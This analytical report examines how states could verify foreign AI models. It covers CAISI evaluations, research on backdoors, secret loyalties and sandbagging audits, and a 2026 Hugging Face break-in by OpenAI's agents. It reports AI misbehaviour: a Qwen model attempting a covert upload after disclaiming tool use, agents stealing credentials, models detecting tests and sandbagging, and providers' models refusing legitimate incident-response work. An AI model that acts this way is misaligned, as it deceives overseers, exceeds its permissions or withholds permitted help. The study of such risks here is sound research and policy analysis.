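DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to rule out mistakes in its own setup. The disagreement came mainly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two with questions that were not public. On one of these, PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have chosen them because DeepSeek did badly on them.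 It also found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the September finding on price.

By July 2026 the finding on hijacking no longer held for Chinese models in general. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked the model, which was developed by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). An automated search for new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones. The model was less consistent in refusing harmful requests. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop working attacks on software. It also answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did.

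Later that month, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reported that K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no defenders.

In CAISI's tests over ten months, Chinese models became stronger, cheaper relative to their ability and, in one case, much harder to hijack. None of the three reports from 2026 gives a score for political narratives, which was the closest the earlier reports came to testing whose interests a model serves.

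### Behaviour and intention

CAISI's results show how a model behaved on particular tasks with particular settings. CAISI described its settings for GLM-5.2 in detail. It tested a compressed version of the model because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to customers, and it warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results. In the safeguard tests, the American models ran with their developers' additional filters, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would if a customer ran it privately. The comparison is fair for a customer choosing between an American service and a downloaded Chinese model, but less fair as a judgement of the developers.

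Some of the samples were also small. If GLM-5.2 refused one such hacking task in four, a sample of ten would still have about a 6% chance of containing no refusals. Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If one question in a million triggered a hidden response, 10,000 randomly chosen questions would have about a 1% chance of including it. Researchers have therefore developed separate tests for hidden behaviour.

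A model may also recognise that it is being tested. After Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, a little-known group called Anzen Research audited the model and published the audit logs. It objected that the British and American test had covered K3's capabilities but not its intent. It found that K3 almost always noticed it was in a test, and that its rate of misaligned behaviour differed several-fold between two configurations. Other researchers would need to confirm these findings, which they can do using the public logs and weights. If the findings are right, a single figure for K3's misbehaviour would mean little unless the configuration were also reported.

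Examiners may catch a model doing something suspicious without learning why. In October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere, a potential competitor of Alibaba, reported that one of Alibaba's Qwen models had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a security test, just after writing that it would not use external tools. The file contained only placeholder text, and Cohere's restrictions blocked the upload. Outside researchers suggested in The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* that Alibaba had probably trained the model on practice tasks that saved files to its own servers. They also objected that Cohere had steered the model by giving it the beginning of a network command to complete. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang agreed that it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation". Whichever explanation is correct, a company running the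 model has good reason to restrict its network access.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." This is also true of American models. Because of this limit, a Chinese developer could pass every available test and remain under suspicion. The Department of Homeland Security had already ordered civilian agencies in October to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems.

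### A rival as examiner

CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win. When it published the DeepSeek results, Lutnick promised his department would "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI." Western journalists have noticed the conflict of interest too. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarked that CAISI probably has its own political agenda.

The Chinese journal 文化纵横 made a similar objection to American threat assessments in September 2026, when it introduced its translation of a report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The introduction, republished as Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), said that the various "security threats" ultimately served to lobby the American state into suppressing China. The journal was criticising CNAS and did not dispute CAISI's measurements, but advocates of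 tougher policies use those measurements. The Just Security article, whose author has also written a report for CNAS, cited CAISI's five evaluations in a case for American action to "degrade China's AI developers." A Chinese company therefore has reason to object to CAISI testing its models, even if every figure is correct.

The best evidence of CAISI's honesty is that it has published results that did not suit Washington. It reported that DeepSeek V4 was good value and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking. It also disclosed that American models had found answers to its tests on the internet. In one set of 40 security challenges, it identified three such cases with GPT-5, one with OpenAI's o3 and none with the DeepSeek models.

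That evidence has become weaker since the summer. The centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) noted that it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. A fuller version of the same Associated Press story, HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Some observers think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence. A foreign government would worry more about selective publication, because if the centre starts publishing again but releases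 only some of its results, nobody outside can tell whether the missing ones favoured Chinese models.

### How far others can repeat the tests

Sceptics can check CAISI's results on open-weight models themselves. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and run it on the public benchmarks with the published settings. This is an advantage over an inspection that only the inspector can attend, and CAISI would run a serious risk of being caught if it published a false score on a public benchmark.

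Outsiders have to trust CAISI's results on the private benchmarks, which for GLM-5.2 included the hijacking test, PortBench and both sets of questions about safeguards. Several of these results are among those that matter most to a security-minded customer. Still, DeepSeek's weaker results on unpublished questions suggest that the secrecy is worthwhile.

Repeated tests may also give slightly different results. CAISI's report of 8 July gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of the ability to attack software, while the joint assessment published on 23 July gave it 24%. Different settings could explain the change, which does not alter the ranking, but the parties to a verification agreement would need to decide in advance how large a discrepancy counts as a failure. The joint assessment of K3 also appeared four days before Moonshot released the weights, so outsiders could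 not immediately repeat it on their own machines.

Independent measurements support CAISI's finding that Chinese models trail the best American ones, but they differ on how the gap is changing. The Decoder reads CAISI's results as showing a widening gap, and contrasts them with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis in which the gap stayed roughly constant. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Britain's institute estimated the gap had narrowed from six to ten months in 2025 to about four months in some cases by July 2026. CAISI's results for hacking ability fit the British figure, since GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from February. None of these comparisons tests the findings on hijacking or political narratives.

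Better agreement on the evaluation results might not change much in Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people there how large a lead over China would be enough. Nobody gave her a clear answer, although evaluations had consistently shown Chinese models behind.

### What China can test in return

Chinese examiners can test American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, just as CAISI tests DeepSeek's, but they can't test the strongest American models this way because those are closed. An institute that used one through an intermediary could not confirm which model had replied. The provider would also see the questions, and might mistake thousands of systematic queries for one of the copying campaigns that American agencies alleged in September 2026.

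CAISI has much better access to Anthropic and OpenAI than Beijing does. It tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for its capability comparisons in July with their outer safeguards disabled, a configuration the public cannot use. Beijing cannot read all the rules for testing American models, because the White House finished a voluntary framework for such tests in August 2026 but had not released it the following month, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

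Chinese companies are not fully open either. Z.ai published no test results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests. Outsiders who have a model's weights can run some of these tests themselves, but they cannot learn about the developer's past failures from the weights.

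China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a government testing office. It represents China in international discussions of AI safety and leaves most technical work to its members. In July 2025, for example, the Shanghai laboratory published risk tests of American and Chinese models. For closed models, such tests rely on black-box access.

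The association does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes that the United States convened in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten founding members included Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. Members have since run joint exercises to check whether different institutes get the same results from the same model. An exercise in early 2025 tested two Western open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, but no Chinese institute took part. Chinese participation would be a modest first step, because nobody would have to hand over a closed model and the examiners could compare their methods openly.

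Britain, unlike China, has been able to test closed American models before their release. In 2024 its institute examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, in both cases with its American counterpart. The companies granted this access voluntarily, as British law did not require it. The institute can test both closed American models and downloaded Chinese ones, but if it acted as an intermediary, Beijing would be relying on an American ally to report on models that Chinese experts could not examine. The institute also published its assessment of Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI.

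## Experiments on finding hidden behaviour in a model

CAISI's evaluations mainly measured what Chinese models can do and how easily outsiders can misuse them. A relying state would also want its examiners to look for loyalties hidden by the builder. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having a "secret loyalty" if someone has deliberately made it advance the interests of a particular actor, the principal, without telling the people who use or examine it. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* lists an adversary state first among the possible principals. A model with a narrow loyalty might take one fixed action when given a specific password, while one with a broad loyalty would look for ways to help its principal in every conversation. Researchers have built models with narrow loyalties to practise finding them, but nobody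 yet knows whether current methods can produce broad ones.

### What mathematics rules out

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone who knows a secret change a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that certain backdoors are undetectable by any test a computer could finish in a practical amount of time. In the paper's example, a bank pays a firm to train a program that judges loan applications. The program is accurate on every sample the bank tries, but the firm keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly.

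The proof concerns classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, and its result depends on what the examiner can see. If the examiner can only submit inputs and read the outputs, a malicious trainer can put an undetectable backdoor into any classifier. No efficient examiner could find even one input on which the backdoored and honest versions differ. This assumes that secure digital signatures are possible, as much of internet security already does.

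Goldwasser and colleagues prove much less about an examiner who has the weights and the training data. Their theorem for this case covers two simple kinds of network and assumes that no computer can efficiently solve certain mathematical problems. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof requires the weights to follow a known random distribution, that a trained language model's weights do not, and that the proof was not accompanied by an experiment on a real system. A later proof extends to language models but depends on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

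An official who can only question an American superintelligence therefore has no general way to establish from its replies that it lacks a backdoor, no matter how many questions he asks. An official who has the weights might do better, since nobody has shown that a practical backdoor in a large language model must be undetectable to someone who has them. The theorem is also not evidence that any particular builder has planted a backdoor.

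Goldwasser and colleagues considered ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. They proved that some backdoors survive when the customer trains the model a little further to disrupt them. Alternatively, the builder could prove that it had run an agreed training procedure correctly, with random numbers that the customer supplied or could check. The researchers consider this promising when the builder contributes only computing power, but much harder when it also contributes expertise, as the builder of a superintelligence would.

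### Searching without knowing the answer

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether four teams of people could discover an objective that the researchers had given a model and trained it to conceal. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting an automated marker's mistakes to earn high scores. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded. According to Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest*, teams succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and the team that could only question the model failed.

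With access to the weights, auditors can watch a model's internal activity as it works. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) note that tools for breaking this activity down into recognisable concepts could recover the hidden objective, while direct questions never did under realistic conditions. Auditors with access to the training data can also look for the examples that taught the behaviour. In their own experiment, Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate 100 conversations from a training set in which one in eight taught a hidden loyalty. Five of the seven conversations that received the highest rating for concern were planted. When only one in 32 taught the loyalty, one of the three rated highest was planted. These numbers are small, but finding even one planted conversation would be enough to start an investigation. They warn that a more sophisticated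 attacker might produce training data that look innocent.

The Anthropic experiment had only four teams and one model, so it cannot show how much of the success came from access to the weights and how much from access to the data. This matters to a relying state because a state that downloads an open-weight model usually gets only the weights. *ToxScreen* (2026) reproduces that situation. Its examiners recovered the planted triggers of effective backdoors by testing a list of candidate phrases and ranking them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. Three methods for constructing triggers by optimisation never found the planted ones.

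*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which examiners did much worse. Britain's AI Security Institute ran it with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. One team made five models, two of which sandbagged, and a team of examiners had 160 person-hours to identify those two. The examiners could question the models and inspect their internal activity, but they judged only one of the five correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and flagged all three harmless models, partly because these had odd habits that looked suspicious.

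The examiners then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could also train the models. This raised their score to two out of five. A single correct demonstration of a task was enough to train both sandbaggers to show their full ability. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it.

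Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that hidden behaviour can survive safety training, and that one form of this training may hide the behaviour instead of removing it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple detectors that read a model's internal activity have since recognised when models of this kind were about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing would score 50%. Lamerton and Roger regard it as an open question whether this would work on models trained to resist detection.

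### Automated audits in 2026

Human auditors are scarce, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and ran it more than 11,000 times on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent could chat with the model as a user would, and in most runs it had one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

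| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied replies that begin with words chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

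The agent's success depended heavily on which behaviour was hidden. Without additional tools, it recognised an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but excessive deference to users in only 17. One behaviour resembled a political loyalty because it depended on who was asking. The model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation. When it could have the model write users' messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

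The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of audits in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity did worse than the best methods of questioning it, which seems to contradict the Anthropic experiment. But this was partly because the agent using the tools ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It often ignored useful tools, followed false leads or failed to work out what a clue meant. A stronger agent might do better with the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that planting each behaviour through narrow additional training may have made their models unrealistically easy to audit.

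*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) reports better results, with a method that succeeded on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and dropped six that did not display the hidden behaviour often or distinctly enough. This was a reasonable way to get a clean test, but it means the result doesn't show whether the method would find less conspicuous behaviours, which a spy agency would presumably prefer.

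### A loyalty to one politician

Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a suspicion was much easier than arriving at the right one. Lamerton and Roger measured how much this matters when the hidden behaviour is political loyalty. They trained models of three sizes to favour a particular politician, which the models did by encouraging users with certain extreme views to act on those views. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations meant to provoke it and almost never in similar conversations about other politicians. Auditors who had been given different amounts of advance information then questioned the models.

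Auditors who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty never detected it. They also failed when they knew the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared but not whom it served. When they knew the name of the politician it served, direct questions produced a true admission or the loyal behaviour in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models. On three other models, whose training data contained a smaller share of planted examples, the best rate was about 3%, or one attempt in 30.

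An American or Chinese examiner would start with an advantage, since the builder's own government is the obvious suspect. The examiner could also ask many questions, so even a 10% success rate per question is useful. If the attempts were independent, 30 would give a 96% chance of at least one success. But Lamerton and Roger counted successes by comparing the answers with a loyalty they already knew. An examiner who did not know the truth would have to decide which suspicious answers to believe. When auditors knew both the politician and the circumstances, even the smallest model that had received no loyalty training gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of automated audits.

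Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible principal in every plausible situation and comparing the results with those for similar figures. At 20 conversations for each combination, ten principals and 1,000 situations would require 200,000 conversations. They say that searching even a moderately broad range of possibilities would take a prohibitive amount of computation. A government could afford more tests than an academic laboratory, but it would still miss the hidden behaviour if the situation that triggers it was not on its list.

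### Scanners for fixed triggers

Examiners have been far more successful at finding the simplest kind of hidden behaviour, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response. A Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with such backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a programme run by the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, records that a scanner called BAIT achieved a perfect score in one round of tests on language models whose triggers were random sentences.

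A scanner may not need to run the model to find a backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger from the weights alone in all 14 ordinary cases. The method failed against backdoors designed to defeat it, although traces of the trigger remained in the weights. Both of Khilar's models were tiny by current standards. The largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion weights, compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek-R1.

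Examiners get poorer results without access to a model's weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a test on six models in which examiners repeatedly fed each model's replies back to it as new questions. This set off backdoors from 23 of 120 starting points, compared with one of 120 when they repeated the same question. On one of the six models, neither method found anything.

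### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive code

Researchers had planted the faults in the models used in these experiments. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike looked for a hidden pattern in DeepSeek-R1, a model that people were already using. Its researchers ran the published weights so that no filter on DeepSeek's own service could affect the results. They set 50 programming tasks and varied a detail irrelevant to the work, such as whether the customer was in Taiwan or was run by Uyghurs. With 121 variations of each task and five attempts at each variation, the model answered 30,250 prompts. Another AI model judged the security of the code. A person checked 85 of its judgements and found that it had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

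DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27.2% of cases when the prompt was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt contained no such detail. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every 100. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan, while Western models almost always complied.

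The Tibet figure alone would be weak evidence. The design allows 250 answers for each variation, and a gap this large between two samples of 250 would arise by chance about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike tested so many variations that a few should look significant by chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for a pattern that recurs across several subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Outsiders can also repeat the test on the same weights.

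Even if the pattern is real, DeepSeek may not have intended it. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that the company trained the model to write insecure code. Training the model to uphold "core socialist values", as Chinese law requires, may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. Other researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly elsewhere, an effect known as emergent misalignment. DeepSeek's training records might show whether the company intended the pattern, but the weights do not include those records.

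An American model has raised the same difficulty. In July 2025 users found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes consulted the stated views of Elon Musk, who controlled the company, before answering politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recounts xAI's explanation that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who made it. A foreign ministry deciding whether to use either model might care little about intent, since bad code and slanted advice do the same damage whether or not anyone planned them. Intent would matter more to a government deciding whether to trust the company's next model.

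### What a suspicious state would need

In the earlier worked example, a state that began with a 50% suspicion needed a test that catches more than 83% of compromised systems, and a state that began at 90% needed more than 98%. Microsoft's scanner caught 88% of the 41 backdoored models in its test. A clean result at that rate would reduce a 50% suspicion to about 11%, which is low enough for the state to rely on the system. However, the sample is too small to fix the rate precisely, and the true rate could be 75%. The state would also have to believe that the builder had used the kind of fixed trigger the scanner looks for.

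The best tool in AuditBench succeeded in 58% of audits. If that were a detection rate, a clean result would lower the state's suspicion from 50% to about 30%, and the state would still refuse to rely on the model. This calculation is generous to the tool, because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour and the agent always made ten guesses. It would also have made ten guesses about a model with no hidden behaviour. Lamerton and Roger's detection rate was zero for a political loyalty when the examiners did not know whom it served, so a clean result there would leave the suspicion at 50%.

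Another assumption in the example was that the test raises no false alarms. The British examiners flagged all three harmless models. Between rivals, errors like that would lead the relying state to give up a sound system and the builder to conclude that the inspection was a pretext.

A hostile state would probably also hide a loyalty more carefully than most of these researchers did. In a practice round of the British game, the team making the models put little effort into deceiving the examiners. Questioning the models mostly worked, although the examiners missed one of the two sandbaggers. Questioning failed against a team that tried harder, even though the examiners had four times as long. Their accuracy therefore depended partly on how hard the other side tried to mislead them, and a state relying on the AI cannot know how hard the builder tried.

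Examiners would find it even harder to test a system more capable than themselves. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that current models can often distinguish a test from real use, and that the newest model from each of three leading American developers did so better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. However, research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) suggests that models behave much the same even when they make such remarks.

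Examiners will also have better AI. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to obtain their testing tools independently of the systems they test. China could use its own best model to examine an American superintelligence, though that model would be the weaker of the two. If the American builder only let China put questions to the superintelligence, even an equally capable examiner would face the limit that Goldwasser and colleagues proved, because it applies to every efficient test.

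## Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model in July 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, used a Chinese model, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, to investigate a break-in, although nobody had shown the model to be free of hidden behaviour. AI agents had entered part of Hugging Face's internal systems and obtained some datasets and login credentials. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done this during an evaluation.

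Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days before OpenAI's announcement, explains why the company chose GLM-5.2. The agents had left a log of more than 17,000 events, and Hugging Face wanted AI to analyse it quickly. It first sent the material to leading commercial models hosted by their providers. The requests were blocked by the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

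Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure. Agents built on the model went through the whole log, reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days.

Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company had used GLM-5.2 to contain the attack "very quickly", Mint reported. The incident report, however, credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis. A monitoring system that also used a language model had already raised the alarm, and the report lists the repairs separately.

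### Why Hugging Face could rely on it

The log contained stolen login details, which Hugging Face would not have wanted to send to Z.ai in Beijing. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, which kept the log and the company's questions to the model away from Z.ai, and so out of reach of China's National Intelligence Law. Hugging Face also counted this as an advantage over the American services, since using them meant sending the same material to another company.

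Z.ai also had no way to interrupt the work. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Z.ai could not retrain Hugging Face's copy, replace it or suspend the company's account. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let the company work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). The month before, customers of Anthropic's Fable had lost access to it for 18 days.

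This independence requires costly hardware. Forkast reports that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, which would take up 744 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. Hugging Face already had suitable machines, as a government would, but many small companies do not.

GLM-5.2 had the narrow task of interpreting records of past events, and nothing in the incident report suggests that it controlled the company's systems or decided on the repairs. Hugging Face also began replacing credentials beyond those it knew the agents had touched, which reduced the harm an incomplete analysis could do, whether the model's omissions were accidental or deliberate.

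Finally, people could check the model's answers. If it reported that the agents had used a certain credential at a certain time, an engineer could look up the log entry. Hugging Face was also working with outside forensic specialists, and OpenAI later contributed to a fuller report on the incident.

It is harder to check that a model has left nothing out. Suppose GLM-5.2 had wrongly dismissed 170 of 17,000 events, or 1%. An engineer who reread 300 events chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If the model had deliberately concealed only five events, the same sample would have less than a 9% chance of including any of them. People could still have reread all 17,000 events, which at a minute each would take one person about seven working weeks, or ten people less than a week.

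These precautions limited the damage a disloyal model could do, without showing that GLM-5.2 was loyal. On the payoffs used earlier (4 for a sound system, 2 for doing without it and −10 for a compromised one), a state would rely only below a 14.3% chance of compromise. If precautions reduce the loss from 10 to 1, relying is the better choice when

4(1 − *p*) − *p* > 2,

which holds when *p* is below 40%. A state that began with a 50% suspicion and lowered it to 28.6% after a clean test would now rely on the system. If the alternative is also poor, and worth only 1, the threshold rises to 60%. Hugging Face was in a similar position, because the commercial models had refused and working by hand would have taken days.

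### What self-hosting leaves open

A company that downloads a model can compare the file's hash with the published one. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that DoorDash, an American delivery company that uses Chinese models, does this. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since publication, but the developer could have trained a hidden behaviour into the model before publishing it.

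Hugging Face did not yet know who was behind the attack when it used a Chinese model to analyse the log. If a Chinese agency had been responsible, a model trained to overlook a few telltale events could have misled the company. Running a second model from another country on the same log would have offered some protection, because the two would be unlikely to conceal the same events.

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that the attack would have been an international crisis if the attacking model had come from a Chinese company. The United States and China have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

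A self-hosted model is also not isolated unless its operator restricts what it can access. A model with internet access could send data out, and attackers could try to hijack it, though GLM-5.2 had resisted hijacking well in CAISI's tests. Uren reports that DoorDash treats all inputs to and outputs from its models as untrusted, including any action a model proposes.

A customer can take these precautions only if it knows which model it is using. In a November 2026 report with the House committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee warned that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products. Cursor, an American programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A fault in Kimi could affect Cursor users who never chose a Chinese model.

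A permanent copy also does not guarantee access to the next version. Companies that build a product around one model may find it hard to switch later. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The House committees note that some Chinese developers' new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

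Criminals can also use the freedom that helped Hugging Face. The committees say that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model with a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite public reports that an attacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn.

### Openness and safeguards

Chinese commentators argued that the case vindicated open models. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told the state-run Global Times that it exposed "structural flaws" in America's closed approach to AI. He argued that openness strengthens security by letting developers and security teams respond more flexibly. Liu Dian of Fudan University urged the two countries to cooperate on monitoring risks and responding to security problems.

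Chen is right that the safeguards kept defenders out, but the incident is stronger evidence for open weights than for Chinese AI. An American open-weight model running on Hugging Face's machines would also have kept the data in-house and avoided the providers' filters. Hugging Face does not say in its report whether it tried one. The model's Chinese origin mattered mainly because, as the House committees concede, American developers offer no open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on price and performance.

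Some Americans also blamed the safeguards. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. According to CNA, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage when attackers have capable models.

Others defended the safeguards. Attackers have tricked models into helping them by posing as defenders, so a provider that believed every customer who claimed to be investigating an attack would also help criminals. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, said that American companies should "rethink the architecture of access rather than abandon safety" and give different customers different capabilities. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on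 hosted models".

In a response that resembled Kothari's proposal, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that places fewer restrictions on trusted customers' security work. This is a sensible remedy for an American company with a good reputation, but OpenAI still decides whom to trust. A Chinese company facing the same emergency could hardly count on being admitted, and a Chinese ministry could count on it even less.

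### American limits on Chinese models

*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) uses the case to argue against a general ban on Chinese models. Sherman accepts that they could contain backdoors, but points out that a ban would have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to defend itself.

The House committees' proposals are narrower than the ban Sherman had in mind. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported that the proposals would prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Hugging Face's investigation would probably have remained legal, unless it had been part of a federal contract. Smalley's (2026) *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* reported that the committees also want an "AI bill of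 materials". Such a list of a product's components would help customers who do not know that the product contains a Chinese model.

The committees acknowledge that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk that users' data will be sent to China. Uren finds their account of the remaining security risks vague. The committees are more persuasive about commercial dependence, for which they have evidence from the companies.

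In late November 2026 the main federal restriction was still the Department of Homeland Security's order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies. The order also covers other companies' tools built on DeepSeek's models, but it does not apply to Z.ai or to private companies in general. The department's reasons mostly concern data that users send to DeepSeek's servers in China. It also warned that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the research it cited concerned DeepSeek's iPhone app. An agency that ran the models on its own isolated machines would not be exposed to the data risk or to flaws in the app.

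The Trump administration has also discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* described this as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions, and reported that officials had stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies. A bill before Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Some companies are already reacting to the political pressure. Cursor, for example, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

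Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes testing all models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and making access to the American market depend on the results. A Chinese developer could then gain access by making a safer model, which would not be possible under a rule based on nationality. But officials would still learn little about a model's hidden loyalties from a pass, so they would probably want stricter rules for sensitive uses.

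### From attack records to a superintelligence

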